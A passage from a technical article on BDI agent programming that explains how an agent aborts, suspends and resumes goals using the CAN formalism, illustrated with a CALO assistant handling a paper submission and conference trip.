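3. It reports a failure of the plan to the goal above. Unless the agent is aborting that goal too, it may now choose another plan for it.

To abort a goal, the agent does the following:

1. It aborts the plan that it is currently running for the goal, if there is one.
2. When nothing below the goal is active any longer, it drops the goal.
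3. It does not try any other plan for the goal.

Each procedure calls the other, so an abort moves down through alternating goals and plans until it reaches plans with no active subgoals. Goals have no abort methods of their own because the agent acts on a goal only through a plan.

An abort passes down the tree because the decision concerns a goal or plan near the top. When Alice cancels her submission, she may not know that OCPLAN1 exists. Everything below the submission goal is there only to serve it, so all of it has to stop.

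The abort methods run from the bottom up, with a subplan's cleanup before its parent's, because a subplan often relies on something its parent plan set up. Suppose the clearance request quotes the paper number. If CALO cancelled the number before withdrawing the request, the manager would have a request that referred to an obsolete number, and the later withdrawal message might be hard to match to anything.

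The bottom-up order also makes abort methods easier to write. The abort method of SMSPLAN only has to cancel the paper number, because CALO will already have run whatever cleanup the clearance plan needed. A programmer can add another way of obtaining clearance, with its own abort method, without changing SMSPLAN. However, the parent's cleanup has to wait for the slowest child's to finish. If withdrawing the clearance request took a day, the obsolete paper number would stay in the registry for that day.

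*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2011) adds two details. If the agent has no plan running for a goal, aborting the goal is the same as dropping it. Once the abort methods have started, the agent can't apply another command to the goal until they finish. For example, Alice could not have CALO suspend the submission halfway through the cleanup.

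### Aborting the manuscript goal

Harland and colleagues trace the procedures on the manuscript example. Alice cancels the submission while the request is with her manager and she is still writing. The order to abort goes from Support Manuscript Submission to SMSPLAN, then to the two parallel goals, and then to OCPLAN1 and TWPPLAN, which have no subgoals. From there CALO works back up:

1. It runs the abort method of OCPLAN1, which cancels the clearance request.
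2. It reports the failure of OCPLAN1 to Obtain Clearance.
3. It runs the abort method of TWPPLAN, which does nothing.
4. It reports the failure of TWPPLAN to Track Writing Paper.
5. It drops Obtain Clearance.
6. It drops Track Writing Paper.
7. It runs the abort method of SMSPLAN, which cancels the paper number.
8. It reports the failure of SMSPLAN to Support Manuscript Submission.
9. It drops Support Manuscript Submission.

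The two parallel branches don't depend on each other, so CALO could deal with TWPPLAN first instead. Only cancelling the paper number has to wait until CALO has dealt with both.

In a run of the group's Prolog prototype, the order to abort arrives at step 7. CALO cancels the request at step 8 and the paper number at step 9. The program ends at step 11, and the run counts as a failure because nobody submitted a paper, although CALO did what Alice asked.

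### Attaching cleanup to actions, plans or goals

Thangarajah and colleagues considered attaching an abort method to each action but gave three reasons for attaching it to the plan instead. Methods for individual actions would add overhead. Programmers design a plan as a single unit, and BDI agents deliberate about it as one. Existing BDI platforms such as JACK and SPARK already attached their failure methods to plans. This precedent makes the proposal easier to adopt but doesn't show that plans are the best place for cleanup.

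The main argument for giving each action its own cleanup is that an abort can arrive at any point in a plan, and a single abort method has to suit every point. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that the programmer will allow for this. But suppose Alice cancels after CALO has chosen OCPLAN1 and before it has sent anything. Unless the abort method checks whether the request was sent, it will withdraw one that the manager never received. With cleanup for each action, the agent only needs to know which actions it has carried out. The software company WSO2 describes a recovery tool of this kind for agents built on language models. The tool logs every action and, if it has to roll back, runs a compensating action for each successful one in reverse order.

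On the other hand, the right cleanup for several actions may not be the sum of the cleanups for each. If CALO had sent the manager a request and two reminders, a single message could withdraw all three. An agent with a compensation for each action would send three messages, unless somebody had written an exception. A programmer writing an abort method for the whole plan can have it send just one.

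Cleanup can also belong to the goal, as in the compensation goals of Unruh and colleagues. Jason, another agent platform, takes a related approach to failures. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge explain in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that when a plan for a goal `g` fails, Jason generates the event `−!g`, for which the programmer can supply cleanup plans. Like other plans, these have preconditions, so the agent can clean up differently in different circumstances. Jason also keeps the failed plan in the intention while the cleanup runs, so the programmer can check which plan failed.

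Cleanup attached to the goal would help when an agent has tried more than one plan. Under the abort procedure, the agent runs only the abort method of its current plan. Suppose OCPLAN1 fails because CALO loses its connection to the mail server after sending the request, and CALO moves on to another plan for getting clearance. If Alice then cancels, CALO runs the second plan's abort method. That method doesn't withdraw the first request, and neither does OCPLAN1's failure method, which is empty in the example.

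Plans are still a reasonable default place for cleanup, since most cleanup depends on how the agent pursued its task. But a programmer who relies on them has to write failure methods as carefully as abort methods, because when a plan fails, its failure method is the agent's last chance to clean up after it.

### The FAb construct

To add cleanup to CAN, Thangarajah and colleagues introduced the construct

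`FAb(P, PF, PA)`

The agent runs the program P. If P fails, it runs the failure method PF, and if it has to abort P, it runs the abort method PA. With this construct, the two plans in the manuscript example become the following library entries, adapted here to the names used above:

```
sms(m) : isconf(m) ← FAb( !apn; !twa; (!oc ‖ !twp); !hps,  !cpn,  !cpn )

oc : true ← FAb( !scr; !wfr(r); ?r = yes,  nil,  !ccr )
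```

Here m is the meeting, which must be a conference, and r is the manager's response. The plan for `oc` withdraws the request only on an abort, since a failure normally means the manager has said no.

FAb can enclose any program, not only a whole plan, and this gives the programmer finer control. As written, the entry for `sms` cancels the paper number even if Alice changes her mind while CALO is still allocating it. The programmer can avoid this by nesting one FAb inside another:

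```
FAb( !apn; FAb( !twa; (!oc ‖ !twp); !hps,  !cpn,  !cpn ),  nil,  nil )
```

CALO now enters the inner FAb only after allocating the number, so it never cancels a number it doesn't have. A programmer can reproduce a saga by nesting a further FAb after each step, because the innermost cleanup runs first.

Thangarajah and colleagues translate every FAb into ordinary CAN code, much as a compiler expands a macro. They added only the waiting guard, `φ :: P`, to the language. CAN's existing rules therefore determine exactly what an abort does, and programmers never have to write or read the expanded code.

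### Recording who works for whom

The translation has to make each abort method wait for the methods below it, but a CAN program doesn't record which plan is below which. When CALO posts the event `!oc`, it looks up an entry for `oc` and runs it. The entry doesn't show that CALO is obtaining clearance on behalf of `sms`. The translation records this by giving each part of the running program a *context*, a list of numbers.

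Whenever the agent enters a FAb, it creates a new *possible abort point*, meaning a part of the program that it can abort separately. Each branch of a parallel construct and each goal construct gets an abort point too. The agent makes up a new number for the point and puts it at the front of the list that belongs to the point above. In the manuscript example, the lists might be these:

| Abort point | Context |
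|---|---|
| SMSPLAN | [1] |
| the branch for Obtain Clearance | [2, 1] |
| the branch for Track Writing Paper | [3, 1] |
| OCPLAN1 | [4, 2, 1] |

The agent identifies a point's ancestors by checking whose lists form the end of that point's list. The clearance branch, [2, 1], is an ancestor of OCPLAN1, [4, 2, 1], but the point with list [3, 1] is not. Each run of a plan gets new numbers. If Alice has two papers in progress, CALO runs the same plans twice with different lists, so aborting one submission does not affect the other.

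μ(v, P) denotes the translation of program P in context v. Each library entry `e : c ← P` becomes `e(v) : c ← μ(v, P)`, and each event `!e` becomes `!e(v)`, so a plan receives the context of whatever called it. The translation leaves actions and belief changes as they are, and handles a sequence of programs part by part. A special action, `prependID(v, v′)`, makes a new list v′ by adding a new number to the front of v. Thangarajah and colleagues mention that an agent able to inspect its own intentions could read the ancestry directly from them, without these lists.

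The agent also keeps some beliefs about abort points and derives others from them:

| Predicate | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `a(v)` | stored belief | v is active |
| `f(v)` | stored belief | the program at v has failed |
| `abort(v)` | stored belief | the agent is to abort v, after everything below it |
| `ancestorof(v, v′)` | v = v′, or ancestorof(v, tail(v′)) | v is v′ itself or lies above it |
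| `nac(v)` | there is no v′ ≠ v with a(v′) and ancestorof(v, v′) | v has no active children |
| `sa(v)` | there is some v′ with abort(v′) and ancestorof(v′, v) | the agent should abort v |
| `san(v)` | sa(v) and nac(v) | the agent should abort v now |

The tail of a list is what remains after removing its first number. By this definition, "no active children" also rules out active grandchildren and active descendants further down.

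If Alice cancels her submission, CALO adds the single belief `abort([1])`, and `sa` immediately becomes true of all four points in the example, down to the bottom of the tree. But `san` is true at first only of the points with nothing active below them. It becomes true of the others one level at a time, moving up the tree as the cleanup below them finishes.

### The translation of FAb

With the two conditions of the goal construct written first, as elsewhere in this article's notation, μ(v, FAb(P, PF, PA)) is

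```
prependID(v, v′); +a(v′);
( Goal( ¬a(v′),
        san(v′) ∨ f(v′),
        (μ(v′, P); −a(v′)) ▷ +f(v′) )
  ▷
  ( ((?sa(v′); μ(v, PA)) ▷ μ(v, PF)); −a(v′); ?false ) )
```

The agent first creates the abort point v′ and marks it as active. It then runs P inside a goal construct, which Thangarajah and colleagues use because it can stop a running program as soon as a condition becomes true. The construct would normally restart a program that ended with neither its success condition nor its failure condition satisfied, so the translation ensures that one of them is. If P succeeds, the agent deletes `a(v′)`, which satisfies the success condition. If P fails, the agent adds `f(v′)`, which satisfies the failure condition.

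The part after the second `▷` runs only if the goal construct fails, either because P failed or because the agent should abort it. The test `?sa(v′)` distinguishes the two cases. If it succeeds, the agent runs the abort method, and if it fails, the agent runs the failure method. The agent then deletes `a(v′)`, which marks this point as finished for the points above it. The last step, `?false`, always fails, which passes the plan's failure up to the goal above. The code relies on abort methods never failing, because the agent would respond to a failed abort method by running the failure method as well.

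Replacing `san(v′)` ("should abort now") with `sa(v′)` ("should abort") in the failure condition would be unsafe. If Alice then cancelled her submission, `sa([1])` would become true at once and the goal construct around the body of SMSPLAN would fail. When a goal construct fails, CAN deletes the whole program inside it, which at that point would include the expanded code for OCPLAN1 and its call to `!ccr`. CALO would delete the call before running it, then cancel the paper number. The registry would be up to date, but the manager would still have the request.

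The inner cleanup could not have run first by chance, either. CAN allows a step inside a goal construct only while neither of the construct's conditions holds, so once `sa([1])` was true, CALO could only delete the contents. With `san([1])`, the condition stays false while OCPLAN1 is active, and OCPLAN1 stays active until its abort method has finished.

The same rule stops CALO from trying other plans for a goal that it is aborting. When OCPLAN1 finishes its cleanup and deletes `a([4, 2, 1])`, `san([2, 1])` becomes true, and CALO has to drop the clearance branch before it can take another step there, so it cannot look for a second plan. If the command had been to abort only OCPLAN1, `san([2, 1])` would have stayed false, and CALO could have tried another plan.

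### The translation of parallel execution

In ordinary CAN, if one parallel branch fails, the whole construct fails, and the other branch disappears along with any cleanup it contains. The translation of μ(v, P1 ‖ P2) prevents this:

```
prependID(v, v′); prependID(v, v″); +a(v′); +a(v″);
( ( Goal( ¬a(v′),
          san(v′) ∨ f(v′),
          (μ(v′, P1); −a(v′)) ▷ +f(v′) )
    ▷ (+abort(v″); −a(v′)) )
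  ‖
  ( Goal( ¬a(v″),
          san(v″) ∨ f(v″),
          (μ(v″, P2); −a(v″)) ▷ +f(v″) )
    ▷ (+abort(v′); −a(v″)) ) );
?(¬abort(v′) ∧ ¬abort(v″))
```

Each branch has its own abort point and runs inside a goal construct, as in the translation of FAb. If the program in one branch fails, the agent adds a belief that it should abort the other branch and marks the failed one as inactive. Both steps succeed, so CAN treats the failed branch as having ended normally, and the other branch can continue with its cleanup. When both branches have ended, the last line tests whether the agent had to abort either of them. If it did, the test fails, and so does the whole construct.

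Now suppose that Alice finds the flaw in her results while the clearance request is with her manager. All four abort points are active, and OCPLAN1 is waiting for a response. The run continues as follows:

| Step | What CALO does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `!twp` fails, and CALO adds `f([3, 1])` | the goal construct in the writing branch fails |
| 2 | adds `abort([2, 1])` and deletes `a([3, 1])` | `sa` is true of [2, 1] and [4, 2, 1], but `san` only of [4, 2, 1] |
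| 3 | drops the wait for a response and runs `!ccr` | the manager learns that Alice no longer needs clearance |
| 4 | deletes `a([4, 2, 1])` | `san` becomes true of [2, 1] |
| 5 | drops the rest of the clearance branch, adds `abort([3, 1])` and deletes `a([2, 1])` | both branches have ended |
| 6 | tests for aborted branches; the test fails, and CALO adds `f([1])` | the goal construct in SMSPLAN fails |
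| 7 | finds that `sa([1])` is false and runs the failure method, `!cpn` | the registry learns that the number is obsolete |
| 8 | deletes `a([1])` and fails | CALO may try another plan for the submission, if it has one |

CALO withdraws the request and then cancels the paper number, as it did when Alice cancelled the submission herself. This time it cancels the number through the failure method of SMSPLAN, because it received no order to abort that plan. The failure moved up the tree from the writing branch, causing an abort in the branch beside it on the way. In step 5, CALO also orders an abort of the writing branch, but this has no effect because that branch has already ended.

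If the manager had approved the paper the day before Alice found the flaw, the clearance branch would already have been complete, so its cleanup would not have run. SMSPLAN would have had to handle the approval left on file.

Harland and colleagues left this kind of abort out of their later combined semantics and listed it as future work. They point out that aborting part of a branch doesn't always make the whole branch fail. In `(G1 ▷ G2) ‖ G3`, for example, an agent that aborts G1 goes on to G2, which may succeed, so it shouldn't abort G3. The 2007 translation already handles this example if the agent aborts G1 alone, because it triggers an abort of the other branch only when the whole program `G1 ▷ G2` has failed or the agent is aborting all of it.

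The cleanup itself has a more serious problem. In step 3, CALO runs `!ccr` in the context [2, 1] just after recording that it should abort [2, 1]. This does no harm if the plan for `!ccr` is a plain sequence of actions. But if that plan has a FAb of its own, the new abort point, perhaps [5, 2, 1], would lie below [2, 1], so `san([5, 2, 1])` would be true from the start. CALO would abort the cleanup plan before its first step, and the manager would never receive the message.

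Thangarajah and colleagues assume that nothing aborts an abort method, but their translation doesn't enforce the assumption when the method uses the new constructs. One remedy would be to run every abort method in an empty context, where it has no ancestor that the agent could be aborting. The plans above would still wait, because OCPLAN1 stays marked as active until its cleanup has finished.

### The translation of goals

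The goal construct that programmers write themselves needs a translation too, because plain CAN would delete any cleanup inside it as soon as the goal's success or failure condition became true. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore move the two conditions out of the construct and into a parallel program, which waits for either to become true and then adds `abort(v′)`, where v′ is the goal's abort point. The plans below run their abort methods from the bottom up, and `san(v′)` then becomes true and ends the goal's program. Finally, the agent tests the success condition to decide whether the goal succeeded or failed.

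The translated goal can also end because the agent is aborting something above it. Here too, the agent waits for the cleanup below the goal to finish before dropping the goal's program. The waiting program then has nothing left to monitor, so it also ends.

This translation covers the case where the company's new policy gives Alice her clearance. The success condition becomes true, CALO aborts the plan that was waiting for the manager, and the goal succeeds. Harland and colleagues later went back to abandoning the current plan when its goal succeeds. They describe this as "generally harmless", but suggest looking for cases where an abort would be better. The pending request is one such case.

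Aborting a goal on success can also trigger cleanup that undoes the success. Suppose the programmer writes Obtain Clearance as a goal with the success condition `positive` and puts the program for OCPLAN1 inside it, with `!ccr` as the abort method. When the manager approves the paper, `positive` becomes true, but OCPLAN1 still has to check the response and record that the paper is clear. If the waiting program acts before those two steps finish, CALO aborts OCPLAN1 and withdraws the request that the manager has just approved. To prevent this, the abort method has to check for a response before it cancels anything.

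## Suspending a goal and resuming it in a changed world

Once an agent has aborted a plan and run its cleanup, it can discard its record of how far the plan had got. If it suspends the plan instead, it must keep that record, because it may continue from the same point days or months later. By then, a login may have expired or a price may have gone up. In their 2008 paper, Thangarajah and colleagues worked out how an agent should suspend a goal, and what it should check and repair before resuming it.

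Their example is Book Conference Travel. Suppose Alice's paper gets in and CALO has authorisation for the trip. It is now collecting travel quotes and registering her for the conference in parallel:

- Goal: Book Conference Travel
  - the trip plan, which needs all of the following:
    - Get Authorisation (done)
    - Goal: Get Quotes
      - request quotes (done), wait for them (under way), submit an invoice (not begun)
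    - Goal: Prepare Registration, in parallel with Get Quotes
      - log in to the conference website (done)
      - Goal: Enter User Details (under way)
      - submit an invoice (not begun)

### Reasons for suspending

If Alice can't pay for both the trip and a new laptop, and no more money is coming, CALO should abort one of the two goals. If her department will top up her account next month, it makes more sense to suspend the less important one until then. Thangarajah and colleagues describe several situations in which suspending can be the rational choice:

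| Reason | Example | When to think again |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over resources | The trip and the laptop draw on the same account. | The account has more money, or the other goal no longer needs it. |
| Conflict between effects | The company forbids a new travel authorisation request while another is pending. | The pending request has an answer. |
| A step that two goals could share | Both goals end with an invoice to the division office, and one invoice could cover both. | The other goal reaches the same step. |
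| Invalid context | The government advises that travel is unsafe. | The advice changes. |
| No usable plan | Only one officer can authorise travel, and the officer is on holiday. | The officer returns. |
| Changed priorities | Alice hears that a new laptop model is coming out soon. | She has looked into the new model. |
| Request from another agent | Alice tells CALO to put the trip on hold. | She asks CALO to continue. |

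When two goals conflict, the agent needs to hold back only the steps that clash. For example, while the trip has priority for the money, CALO can keep comparing laptops but can't buy one.

A BDI agent normally fails a goal when it has no usable plan for it. In the example above, Alice would miss the trip because an officer was on holiday. Suspending the goal is better if the agent expects a plan to become usable or can generate a new one itself.

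Waiting to share a step is risky. If CALO holds back the laptop invoice until the trip reaches the same step, and Alice then cancels the trip, the laptop goal could wait forever. To prevent this, CALO would have to reconsider the laptop goal when the trip reached the invoice step or ended for any reason.

In each of these situations, the agent could also abort the goal or carry on with it. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, the decision should depend on how committed the agent is to the goal. That commitment can reflect the goal's utility, priority and deadline, its expected cost and chance of success, the effort already spent, its interactions with other goals, and how many goals and agents depend on it. If CALO cancels a flight, for example, Alice pays the cancellation fee and misses the conference. If another agent had delegated the booking to CALO, CALO would also break an obligation.

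The effort spent so far may not belong on this list. CALO can't recover that time, so it should affect the decision only if an interruption would force CALO to repeat the work. The paper gives no method for weighing the factors against each other.

### The reconsideration condition

When an agent suspends a goal, it attaches a reconsideration condition, which determines when the agent should consider the goal again. It can also record how long it expects the suspension to last. If CALO suspends the trip for lack of money, the condition might be that Alice's account has received more funds. Once the condition is true, CALO includes the trip in its next round of deliberation. It can then resume the trip, abort it, leave it suspended under the same condition or a new one, or start some other task first.

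Thangarajah and colleagues want the agent to deliberate before it resumes a goal, even when the condition is true, because the condition covers only the obstacle that the agent knew about when it suspended the goal. Suppose CALO has suspended both the trip and the laptop goals until there is money, and €1,000 arrives. Both conditions become true at once, but resuming both goals would recreate the conflict that made CALO suspend them. Alice may also have stopped needing the laptop. By default, though, their design resumes the goal when the condition becomes true, so the agent deliberates first only if the programmer supplies the deliberation.

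The programmer also has to consider that the condition may never become true. If the department never tops up the account, CALO won't reconsider the trip, and the travel authorisation will stay on file long after the conference. Adding the registration deadline to the condition would prevent this, since CALO would then reconsider the trip when the money arrived or the deadline came, whichever was earlier.

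### Pausing the tree, then suspending from the top

The agent suspends a goal in two passes. First, it tags the goal and everything active below it in the tree as inactive, so that they take no further steps. Then it starts again from the top, runs each plan's suspend method, and tags the parts as suspended once they have had their cleanup.

Without the first pass, the lower plans would keep running while the agent dealt with the upper ones. Suppose the trip plan has a suspend method that takes an hour because CALO must wait for an answer from Alice's department. In that hour, CALO could finish entering her details and send the division office an invoice for a trip she had just put on hold.

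In the second pass, the agent suspends a goal as follows:

1. It marks the goal as suspended and attaches the reconsideration condition.
2. If it has not yet chosen a plan for the goal, it stops there.
3. Otherwise, it suspends the plan.

To suspend a plan, it takes these steps:

1. It runs the plan's suspend method, if there is one.
2. It marks the plan as suspended, unless the suspend method has aborted the plan or let it continue.
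3. It suspends whatever the plan was doing. It treats a subgoal as a goal to suspend, lets an action finish, and switches off a wait.

A suspend method can release resources and notify people. For example, the suspend method for collecting quotes might have CALO tell the company's travel office that the trip is on hold. A suspend method can also determine what happens to the plan. If registering for the conference takes only a minute, CALO could abort the registration plan and start again later. If the plan is nearly finished and uses nothing that other goals need, CALO could let it finish.

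An agent suspends a goal from the top down because the parent plan's suspend method may abort a subgoal or let it finish, and the agent doesn't know which until it has run that method. If CALO dealt with Enter User Details first, it might log out of the website and then find that the registration plan's method would have let it finish the form. When an agent aborts a goal, it can clean up from the bottom because it already knows that everything below has to end.

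With the top-down order, a parent can't rely on its subgoals having cleaned up first. If SMSPLAN gave up the paper number during a suspension, CALO would cancel the number before withdrawing the request that quotes it. Aborting avoids this by working from the bottom up. A programmer who needed that order when suspending would have to make the parent's method do the subgoal's cleanup as well.

If the agent has not yet carried out any steps of a plan, Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that it drop the plan rather than fail it, because a failure could make it look for another plan immediately. When the agent resumes the goal, it chooses a plan again and may pick a different one. This seems an advantage, since the new choice will be based on current beliefs. Thangarajah and colleagues left this shortcut out of their formal semantics because it would have required a significant change to CAN.

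### Resuming a plan

Resumption also works from the top down. The agent removes the mark from the goal and resumes the plan it had been using. If it had not chosen a plan, it selects one in the usual way. To resume a plan, the agent runs the plan's resume method, if there is one, and then resumes its subgoals.

If the plan has no resume method, the agent checks the plan's in-conditions. If they hold, the plan continues from where it stopped. If not, the agent aborts the plan and tries another for the same goal. A resume method replaces this check, so the programmer should include in the method any test the plan still needs.

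The agent does not check preconditions when it resumes a plan, since it chose the plan before the suspension. CALO can therefore resume a plan for getting authorisation while the responsible officer is on holiday. This may be harmless if the officer's deputy deals with requests already in the queue. Otherwise, the programmer has to make the resume method check the preconditions.

Under the default, a small change in the world can make a whole task fail. Suppose Alice puts the trip on hold for a week, and the website logs CALO out. When CALO resumes the plan for Enter User Details, it finds that the in-condition of an active web session is false, so it aborts the plan and looks for another. It finds none, so the goal fails, and the failure spreads up the tree to the trip plan. Alice may lose her trip, although CALO could have logged in again in a few seconds.

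Thangarajah and colleagues recommend a resume method that restarts the same plan. This method would have to log in first, because logging in is a step of the registration plan above. Restarting suits a website that discards half-completed forms. If the website keeps them, the resume method can instead belong to the registration plan and just reactivate the session, as in Thangarajah and colleagues' formal example. Resumption works from the top down, so CALO has a valid session again before it returns to the form.

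### Keeping suspended plans up to date

A resume method repairs only the changes that its programmer anticipated. In their closing discussion, Thangarajah and colleagues consider what an agent should do when the conditions attached to a suspended goal no longer hold. It could abort the goal, which allows for cleanup, or leave it suspended and adopt a new intention to restore the conditions. Here they want the agent to check preconditions as well as in-conditions, although their default for plans ignores preconditions. As a way to do this, they cite work by Hisashi Hayashi's group on tracking the conditions of a whole hierarchy of suspended goals and finding actions that would restore those conditions.

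In *Dynagent*, Hayashi, Tokura and colleagues (2009) study an agent that has to interrupt its plan for an emergency. Earlier designs combined planning with quick reactions, on the assumption that a reaction would be short and not change the situation much. But an emergency can require a plan of its own, and carrying out that plan may change the world so much that the agent can't easily return to what it was doing. Their agent therefore keeps modifying its suspended plans while it carries out the emergency plan.

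Suppose CALO interrupts the conference booking to send Alice to an urgent client meeting, and the meeting uses up her travel budget. Under the 2008 rules, CALO would discover the shortfall when it resumed the booking, and only if an in-condition or a resume method covered it. An agent like Dynagent would revise the booking plan as soon as the money was gone, perhaps by adding a request for more funds, so the plan would fit the new situation by the time the meeting was over.

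Dynagent can do this because it is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which builds a plan by breaking tasks into smaller ones. To revise a plan this way, it needs a description of what each action requires and changes, whereas a BDI agent can run plans from its library without one. The revisions also take computing time during an emergency, when the agent may have little to spare, and some will be wasted if the world changes again before it resumes. Continuous revision is therefore most useful when the agent must be able to resume quickly. For a trip on hold for a month, CALO could wait and revise the plan once.

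### The formal version

As they had done for aborts, Thangarajah and colleagues defined suspension as a translation into CAN. They again use context lists to record which part of the program belongs to which. In the example, the trip has context [0], the quotes [1, 0], the registration [2, 0] and the user details [4, 2, 0], and the parent of a context is its tail. Three stored beliefs control suspension, and the agent derives two conditions from them:

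| Predicate | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `h(v)` | stored belief | halt v and everything below it |
| `c(v)` | stored belief | let v continue although its parent has paused |
| `s(v)` | stored belief | the suspend method of v has finished, and its resume method has not |
| `H(v)` | h(v) ∨ (H(parent(v)) ∧ ¬c(v)) | v should pause |
| `a(v)` | ¬H(v) ∧ ¬s(v) | v is active and may take a step |

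In the 2007 abort semantics, `a(v)` was a stored belief that the agent had started v and not finished it. Here it is a derived condition, and it becomes false as soon as v has to pause.

The translation makes every basic step wait until its part of the program is active. Suppose the original plan for collecting quotes is

`request; received :: nil; !invoice`

In context v, with shortened names and 3.v standing for the list v with 3 in front, it becomes

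`a(v) :: request; (a(v) ∧ received) :: nil; a(3.v) :: !invoice(3.v)`

If the quotes arrive while the trip is on hold, CALO comes to believe `received`, but `a(v)` is false, so the plan doesn't advance. When the trip resumes, CALO passes the wait immediately. The quotes may be out of date by then, and the translation doesn't check their age. A careful resume method would delete `received` and ask for new quotes if the old ones had expired.

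The translation also adds `a(v)` to the success and failure conditions of any goal construct inside a plan, so a goal can't end while its plan is suspended. If a colleague registers Alice during the suspension, CALO will still reactivate the web session when it resumes, before it detects that it has nothing left to enter.

Thangarajah and colleagues had to change CAN's waiting guard slightly. In the 2007 version, the guard on an event disappeared once its condition had held. An agent could pass the guard, receive an order to suspend, and still go on to choose a plan for the event. The plan's steps would wait, but the agent might have chosen a different plan if it had waited to choose. In the 2008 version, the guard stays in place while the agent chooses a plan and, if that plan fails, while it chooses a replacement.

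### The monitor program

A second program runs in parallel with each plan and calls its suspend and resume methods, PS and PR. For a plan in context v, this monitor is

```
π(v, PS, PR) =
  ( h(v) ∨ (H(v) ∧ s(parent(v))) ) :: PS;   +s(v);
  ( ¬H(v) ∧ ¬s(parent(v)) ) :: PR;          −s(v)
```

The monitor waits until v itself is ordered to suspend, or until a pause is passed down after the parent's suspend method finishes. It then runs PS and records that v is suspended. Once v no longer has to pause and its parent is no longer suspended, the monitor runs PR and deletes the record. Because each monitor waits for `s(parent(v))` to change, suspend and resume methods both run from the top down.

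A library entry `e : c ← P` becomes

```
e(v) : c ←
  +q(v);
  ( ( (μ(v, P); −q(v)) ▷ (−q(v); ?false) )
    ‖ Goal( ¬q(v), false, π(v, PS, PR) ) )
```

Here μ(v, P) is the plan with its guards, and `q(v)` records that the plan is still running. Because CAN's goal construct is persistent, the monitor restarts after a suspension and resumption, so it is ready for the next suspension. When the plan ends, the agent deletes `q(v)`, which also ends the monitor.

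Now suppose that Alice puts the trip on hold while CALO is waiting for quotes and entering her details. The suspend method for the quotes notifies the travel office, and the resume method tells it to go ahead. The registration has an empty suspend method and a resume method that reactivates the web session. The other methods are empty. The last four columns show the state of each part after each change:

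| What CALO does | Trip | Quotes | Registration | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds `h([0])` | paused | paused | paused | paused |
| adds `s([0])` | suspended | paused | paused | paused |
| notifies the travel office; adds `s([1, 0])` and `s([2, 0])` | suspended | suspended | suspended | paused |
| adds `s([4, 2, 0])` | suspended | suspended | suspended | suspended |
| deletes `h([0])` when Alice wants to continue | suspended | suspended | suspended | suspended |
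| deletes `s([0])` | active | suspended | suspended | suspended |
| tells the travel office to go ahead and reactivates the session; deletes `s([1, 0])` and `s([2, 0])` | active | active | active | suspended |
| deletes `s([4, 2, 0])` | active | active | active | active |

Adding the single belief `h([0])` completes the whole first pass, because it makes `H` true of the trip and everything below it. Deleting that belief doesn't restart anything immediately, because the `s` beliefs keep each part from continuing until the agent has run its resume method. CALO returns to the form in the last row, after reactivating the session.

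### Letting one subgoal continue

If CALO has only a few fields left to fill in on the registration form, it may be better to finish them than to leave the form half complete for a week. The programmer can arrange this by giving the registration plan the suspend method `+c(4.v)`, where 4.v is the context of Enter User Details.

When Alice puts the trip on hold, CALO pauses everything as before, including the form. It then suspends the trip and runs the suspend method of the registration plan, which adds `c([4, 2, 0])`. By the definition of `H`, Enter User Details no longer has to pause and becomes active again. CALO completes the form but does not go on to the invoice, because that step has its own context, [5, 2, 0], and still has to pause.

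The monitor for the form waits for `s([2, 0])`, which CALO adds only after running the registration plan's suspend method. By then `c([4, 2, 0])` is already in place, so the monitor never starts suspending the form. If the monitor could start as soon as the pause began, it might run the form's suspend method before CALO had decided to let the form continue.

The resume method of the registration plan should delete the belief `c([4, 2, 0])`. Otherwise, if Alice put the trip on hold again before CALO had finished the form, CALO would keep working on the form from the start of the new suspension, before the suspend method could prevent this.

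### Gaps in the translation

The monitor protects only subgoals that have already begun. Suppose Alice puts the trip on hold after CALO has logged in but before it has started on the form. Enter User Details has no monitor yet, so CALO never adds `s([4, 2, 0])`. When CALO later deletes `h([0])`, the condition `a([4, 2, 0])` becomes true at once, and CALO can start filling in the form before it has reactivated the session. One remedy is to keep a subgoal waiting while anything above it is still suspended, unless a `c` belief exempts it. Harland and colleagues later made the posting of an event wait until the plan that posts it is ready, which prevents this problem for subgoals of this kind.

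The suspend and resume methods can also block themselves. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that nothing suspends these methods, but in their example CALO notifies the travel office by posting an event in the context [1, 0], the same context as the quotes. If the plan for that event has gone through the translation, each of its steps waits for `a([1, 0])`, which is false because CALO is suspending the quotes, so CALO couldn't tell the travel office about the hold until it was over. As with abort methods, the cleanup needs its own context, with nothing above it that the agent could suspend.

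Thangarajah and colleagues left aborts out of this semantics to keep it simple. A suspend method can let a subgoal continue, as with the form, but it can't abort one, even though the possibility of aborting a subgoal was their main argument for working from the top down. The semantics also doesn't check pre- or in-conditions on resumption. The default response to an expired session, aborting the plan and trying another, therefore exists only in the informal account. If Alice cancels the trip while it is on hold, CALO has no rule for cleaning up what remains.

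The translation also lacks reconsideration conditions. It describes what happens after CALO deletes `h([0])`, but not when CALO should delete it. If the money arrives and neither Alice nor another part of the program acts on it, the trip stays suspended.

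## Stopping goals of different types, including maintenance goals

Some goals, such as submitting a paper or booking a trip, end once they are achieved, and the agent can then forget them. An agent may also have a maintenance goal, such as keeping its battery charged for as long as it operates. Such a goal needs no action most of the time, so there is often no half-finished plan to stop. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) describes a life cycle that covers both types of goal. Its example is a team of three robots searching for survivors of an air crash. Each robot has a four-hour battery and must return to base to recharge before it runs out. A robot that finds a survivor can call the others to help carry the person to base.

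### Perform, achieve and maintain goals

A *perform* goal is to carry out a task, such as searching an area. It succeeds when one of its plans runs to completion, whatever the resulting state of the world. An *achieve* goal is to bring about a state, such as having a survivor at the base. If a plan finishes and the state doesn't hold, the agent looks for another plan. Thangarajah and colleagues (2011) illustrate the difference by giving an agent three copies of the same goal. If it is a perform goal, the agent does the task three times, unless a plan fails, but if it is an achieve goal, the agent may have to act only once, because the first success can satisfy the other two copies.

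A *maintain* goal is to keep a condition true. Its full form is

`maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F)`

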